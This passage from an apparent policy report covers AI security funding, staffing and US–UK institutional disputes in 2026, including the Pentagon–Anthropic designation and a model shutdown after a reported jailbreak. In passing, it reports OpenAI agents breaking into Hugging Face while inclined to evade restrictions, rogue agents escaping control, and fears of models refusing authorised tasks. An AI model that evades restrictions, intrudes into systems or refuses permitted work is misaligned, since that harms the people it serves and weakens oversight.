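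The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for a race in which competitors release unsafe systems. Weapons and cyberattacks that use AI were also among the five most severe risks.

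Security vulnerabilities in AI systems are a separate entry. In a scenario with practical safeguards, the experts put every risk above 5% but only five above 10%. Vulnerabilities were not among those five, so the estimate for them lies between 5% and 10%. The entry may understate how much security matters, because part of the harm from poor security falls under other headings. For example, a thief who steals weights gains a model's dangerous capabilities, and someone who hijacks an agent can use it in a cyberattack.

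The order of the risks is more useful to a funder than the percentages. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. Either the risks overlap heavily or the experts overestimated many of them. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, so they are not measured frequencies.

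The experts held developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing the risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most exposed, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. This matches the problem in the earlier spending example, where the firm could prevent a loss that fell mostly on others. A hub can help users protect their own systems, but users cannot secure a developer's data centre, which takes spending by the developer, a rule that requires it, or public money.

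The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the data or the analysis. The bank has no obvious reason to prefer one of these rankings to another.

A funder cannot choose projects from a ranking of dangers alone, even a correct one, because there may be no project that reduces a severe risk by much. The ranking is still useful for identifying risks where even a small reduction would be valuable. For example, lowering the chance of a $100 billion loss by one hundredth of a percentage point is worth $10 million on average.

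### What the public testers have to spend

CAISI, the US model-testing unit, also received $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. The fund's managers have preferred full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If CAISI has to repay the full loan, it can spend the money sooner but won't have more to spend in the long run.

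Britain spends far more on UK AISI than the United States spends on CAISI. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing. Transformer says the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which implies that CAISI has fewer than about 35 people. Six times CAISI's $15 million a year is $90 million, so the funding figures are consistent only if the £360 million covers several years.

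In October, Britain's finance ministry promised the institute another £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package includes £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

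| Body | Latest public figure | Staff | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10m for fiscal 2026, plus about $5m a year from a loan | Probably fewer than 35 | What Congress will provide for fiscal 2027 |
| UK AISI | £360m, plus £120m announced in October | About 100 | How long each sum has to last |
| UK vulnerability centre | £70m | Unknown | How long the money has to last |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Unknown | How long the money has to last |
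| US clearinghouse for software flaws | No specific request for fiscal 2027 | Unknown | Which existing budgets pay for it |

The Star also lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore but gives no budgets. Without those budgets, the figures here can't show whether Britain's spending is unusually high or the United States' unusually low.

### More duties, uncertain money

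American politicians from both parties want to give CAISI more money. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million, but he had withdrawn an amendment for that amount. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law.

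The first draft of that law for fiscal 2027 is less generous. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offers CAISI up to $15 million, some of which must pay for grants on chip security. If the grants took $5 million, CAISI would have the same $10 million as before for everything else. The committee also wants NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, to write a voluntary security framework for AI systems and guidance on open-source models, each within 180 days, but it would cut NIST's budget by $547 million, or about 30%.

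The White House had asked for a deeper cut to NIST, of $993 million, and a $707 million cut to CISA, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. Congress has largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST, but a spending bill in January set CISA's budget at $2.6 billion, about $300 million below the previous level, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

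These cuts matter for the cheap projects in the agenda. NIST is the obvious body to write at least three of the ten most cost-effective items: the standards, the glossary and the risk framework for agents. The work would cost little, but it needs experienced staff, who are hard to replace once an agency has let them go.

No one knows yet which figures Congress will enact. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that funds military construction until 11 December, mostly at last year's level. CAISI probably has similar short-term funding, which would make it risky to hire people for more than a few months.

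Executive Order 14409 gave agencies more work, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing appropriations. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. The Senate's draft bill would hold the Treasury's central cyber security account at its 2026 level of $59 million. If the clearinghouse draws on that account, other spending from it will have to shrink. The order also promises more cyber tools and services to states and local authorities, again with no clear source of funds.

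### Hiring people who could earn ten times as much

CAISI lacks money, and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it also has less manpower, fewer technical staff and less computing power than the big technology companies (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

For some tests, people are the scarcer resource. At the median price, UK AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 in total, but the network took five months to build. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 33 specialists for a year and leave almost nothing for computers.

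UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies, at least ten times the institute's top rate. Conflict-of-interest rules can cost people more than the salary gap. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined, and the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion.

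Governments therefore appeal to public service and offer short stays. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needs to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and some at the British institute use the same phrase. A tour is easier to accept than a career on government pay. If people stay for two years, though, a unit of 100 has to replace 50 every year, and some will leave for companies whose models they have just tested. A waiting period before they can join such a company would protect the tests but make recruiting harder.

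The June order told the government's personnel office to expand the hiring of cyber security specialists through a programme called US Tech Force. A quicker application process helps with candidates who would accept the salary but not a six-month wait, though it doesn't raise the salary. Politics can also put people off. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. CAISI still has well-regarded staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

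When specialists are scarcer than money, a funder should rank projects by their benefit per year of specialist time. Suppose one project brings 60 units of benefit for $3 million and a year's work from ten specialists, and another brings 40 units for $4 million and a year's work from four. The first gives twice as much benefit per dollar, but the second gives 10 units per specialist instead of 6, so an agency that has spare money but cannot fill its posts should choose the second. The agenda's average effort rating combines money, staff and coordination in one number, and an agency would have to separate them before using the ranking to assign its own people.

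## Recognising what stops institutions from acting on security

An institution can have money, specialists and a leader who calls security a priority, and still fail to act. In firms, the cause is often pressure to ship products and divided responsibility for security. Governments face other obstacles, with several well-documented examples in Washington in 2026.

Reporters learned much about these disputes from anonymous officials. They often know what happened, but some of them lost the argument they describe. Orders, letters, court records and vacant posts are better evidence because outsiders can check them.

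### Agencies that want the same task

When two agencies have overlapping duties, each has a reason to want the whole task, since the winner can expect more staff, money and influence. Either may withhold information or push for the other to stop work. Some overlap is useful, because a second tester can catch the first one's mistakes. The harm comes when one agency stops before another has taken over.

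This seems to have happened to CAISI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The article's sources for all of this are unnamed.

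Later events partly support the account. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. However, the results of CAISI and UK AISI's joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 became public in July, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions published assessments of two more Chinese models, without giving dates. Officials may have let CAISI report on foreign competitors but not on American developers, though nobody has documented such a rule.

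White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together, without confirming or denying the instruction. Pausing publication while officials decide what to classify could be sensible, but that defence is weaker in November than it was in June because the White House declared the new testing framework complete on 3 August.

Accounts of CAISI's leadership also differ. The Journal reports that the White House asked Collin Burns to resign in April, which some officials attribute to the administration's feud with Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's version, that it chose Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. Nobody disputes that Burns lost the post within days, but the motive remains an inference. Fall resigned in July, and NDTV reports that the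 administration gave no reason. CAISI has had only an acting director since.

CISA's absence from the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that President Trump announced in October, is weaker evidence of a turf war. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, described the agency as "nowhere to be seen" in the project. But the force will coordinate with agencies including CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, according to the Hindustan Times. CISA also had other work. Executive Order 14409 had given it several tasks, and in June it was making nearly 200 job offers to rebuild its staff, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026).

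The personal rivalries are even harder to verify. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while allies of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Huston said on the record that the two men were working closely together. Days earlier, the Journal had described the June order as a win for them both. The two men may have agreed on the policy but disagreed about who should run it.

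When two agencies have nearly the same task on paper, an observer can detect this obstacle without knowing anyone's motives by checking whether the work one of them did in public continues elsewhere. CAISI, the civilian unit, went largely quiet while the new testing process stayed secret. In an orderly transfer, the new testers would have published summaries as CAISI's reports stopped.

### Coordination in place of a decision

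When a problem concerns many departments, the easiest response is to set up a group. It shows concern, costs little and takes power from nobody. Departments can then postpone their own decisions until the group reports. If every member must accept the report, it is likely to leave out the hardest questions.

Trump announced the leaders and duties of the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. CNN (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The deadline is 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone still doubles every five months, it will grow by about 70% in that time.

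At its first meeting, the force adopted a charter and asked another advisory body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for a study of the risks, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton gave a more favourable account, saying the meeting had set out a way to ensure that AI companies carry out the accord they signed at the White House in September. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration still had not said how it would monitor compliance.

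Two other federal groups appeared within days of that meeting:

| Group | Main task | What it can do on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal policy and report on risks | Make recommendations to the president |
| Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force | Sort out overlapping investigations and propose enforcement priorities | Ask prosecutors to notify it about AI cases |
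| Federal CISO Council's working group | Develop ways for agencies to govern AI and make faster decisions with it | Advise agencies' heads of security |

The Justice Department's group is easier to defend than its name suggests. ExecutiveGov reports that it absorbed a task force from January, including its staff and open matters, so the department still has only one such group. Coordination is useful because two offices investigating the same company could duplicate work or take contradictory positions. Prosecutors may also skip the notification in an emergency.

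The CISO Council brings together the heads of security at federal agencies. Michael Duffy, the acting federal head of security, justified its working group by saying that agencies would have no time to adapt after a major incident. "I am not waiting on something catastrophic," he said, according to MeriTalk. That is a good reason to prepare early, but the group has to produce something agencies can use before the next incident.

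The Super Intelligence Force has less direct power over the problem it was set up to examine. Its reported charter covers whether AI developers should be legally required to notify the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. California, New York and the EU have already written some reporting duties into law. As De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an executive order can impose mandatory rules only under powers that an existing law grants, so the force would need Congress to create a new federal duty. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the force for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

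Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and he cites how financial regulators manage risk. A slow, well-informed decision can also be better than a quick one made by a single department. The force is only two months old, so nobody can yet show that it has replaced a decision officials would otherwise have made.

A task force is more likely to lead to action if its founding document names a decision, a deadline and a person who must act on the result. The task force has a deadline and two recipients for its report, but neither has publicly committed to act on it. After February, a bill, a budget request or a changed rule would be useful evidence of action. If the report mainly recommends further study, the critics will have a much stronger case.

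### A contract dispute that became a security risk

Security powers take effect quickly, courts often defer to the officials who use them, and the evidence can stay secret. These features are valuable in an emergency, but they also help an official who wants to win an unrelated dispute. Once developers expect officials to use security powers this way, they may treat a real warning as a bargaining move, or hesitate to tell the government about flaws in their own models.

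The best-documented case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

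On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The company received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, had e-mailed Anthropic's chief executive about new contract language, saying they were "very close here". Michael is now one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

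Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts reviewed the designation:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 power to exclude suppliers when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
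| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised tasks |
| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on all business with contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no sound basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government had backed away from claiming that the company had a backdoor into deployed systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Both sides agreed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans.

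The majority on the Washington court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling but held that the law before it did not require a bad motive, Huamani reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that Katsas took seriously the prospect of a model shutting down during a military operation.

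The finding that Anthropic cannot reach deployed models removes only part of that concern, because the company still trains each new version. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. A model's training could cause similar refusals in a military system. However, the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the California record contains no explanation of why those tests would miss such a problem.

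Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November.

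The designation has defenders outside the government. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in unrelated work. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* notes that the Justice Department later told the California court the directives would not prohibit such use.

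One sign that a penalty is being used as leverage is that it comes before the risk assessment. Hegseth named the penalty on 24 February and tied it to a contract clause, six days before the date on the memo that assessed the risk. Another sign is a penalty much broader than the danger, such as a ban on business unrelated to military systems. Both signs come from court records. Under the appeals ruling, the Pentagon also had a lawful security reason for part of what it did, so the case is stronger evidence of mixed motives than of pure pretext.

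### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's second clash with the US government began on Friday 12 June, when the government, citing a fear of misuse, ordered the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

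The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, and that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been lifted. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The reason for the shutdown is less certain than its dates. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company understood that someone had got Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and said other public models could do the same.

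Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives the administration's version. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Bessent the day before to warn that users could bypass the models' safeguards, and officials thought Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously. The White House also said Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without any threat of export controls, and denied that it had refused to fix the later problem. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gives suspected Chinese access as the reason for the order.

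These explanations would call for different remedies. A restriction on foreigners makes sense if the main danger is access by a rival state, but less sense against a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many security experts who had seen the Amazon report considered the government's response an overreaction. Without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether those experts were judging all the evidence or only part of it.

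A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated" to the shutdown. No public document contradicts this, so the claim that officials were continuing that dispute remains an allegation. The record does show that the government could use export controls to obtain cooperation that Executive Order 14409 had described as voluntary ten days earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to address risks in its current models and to work with the government on releases of future ones.

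The shutdown probably also affected how other developers understood voluntary requests. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers". The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could examine how the Anthropic order affects industry compliance.

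The government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous release at short notice. Anthropic itself accepts this but wants the law to set a fair and transparent process. De Mooy proposes written reasons, an appeal to another authority and a maximum period for review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. A restriction that begins and ends without a public account of the danger, or of what removed it, is a warning sign. The 19-day shutdown fits this description, though secrecy alone does not prove an improper motive.

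Customers had the more practical problem of losing service. If the firm with the e-mail assistant had built it on Fable, the assistant would have stopped working that Friday evening, though the firm had done nothing wrong. A tested second model to switch to would have limited the disruption.

### What a security agenda leaves out

An institution can also work hard on security while neglecting harms that are not considered security problems. The word "security" draws attention to attackers, foreign states and dangerous AI abilities. A hospital's AI system that misses a disease more often in one group of patients may harm many people without any attacker being involved. If a testing body is responsible only for security, its staff have no reason to look for this error.

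The change in Washington began with a turn towards innovation. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Lutnick said that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the new focus as "innovation" over "safety". By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks.

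Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government announced the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Both statements could be true if the institute had previously done little work on bias.

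Britain and the US narrowed their agendas differently. Britain's new National Agentic Security Unit will investigate rogue agents, so a model that escapes its developer's control counts as a security problem even without a human attacker. The US pre-release scheme selects models by cyber ability alone. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they were skilled at hacking and inclined to get around restrictions. A less skilled model with the same inclination could fall below the US threshold, and the scheme would not require officials to examine it.

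The best argument for a narrow mission is that a small team can do only a few things well. With 33 specialists, CAISI could assign three people to each of 11 kinds of harm, or 11 people to each of three kinds. Three people could easily spend a year building one realistic test network. Security may also be easier to fund when politicians disagree about bias and speech but agree about foreign hackers.

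UK AISI's recent work is consistent with this defence. But the institute had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic under its old name, and its larger budget could explain much of the difference between it and CAISI. Nobody has compared either institute's work with what it would have achieved under a broader mission.

The US agenda may also be widening again. The study that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned covers biosecurity and the control of models as well as cyber security, and the force's own report is supposed to cover civil liberties. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires AI used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These are plans and requirements for the government's own systems, so they don't yet replace independent tests of commercial models.

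An observer can find out what work was lost when an institution changed its name by comparing the harms it tested for before and after the change, then checking whether another body has taken over each one it stopped testing for. For example, a civil rights regulator could take over work on bias if it has staff who can test hiring software. If no other body has the task, the staff and access to the systems, the government has dropped the work, even if the original institution is now more productive.
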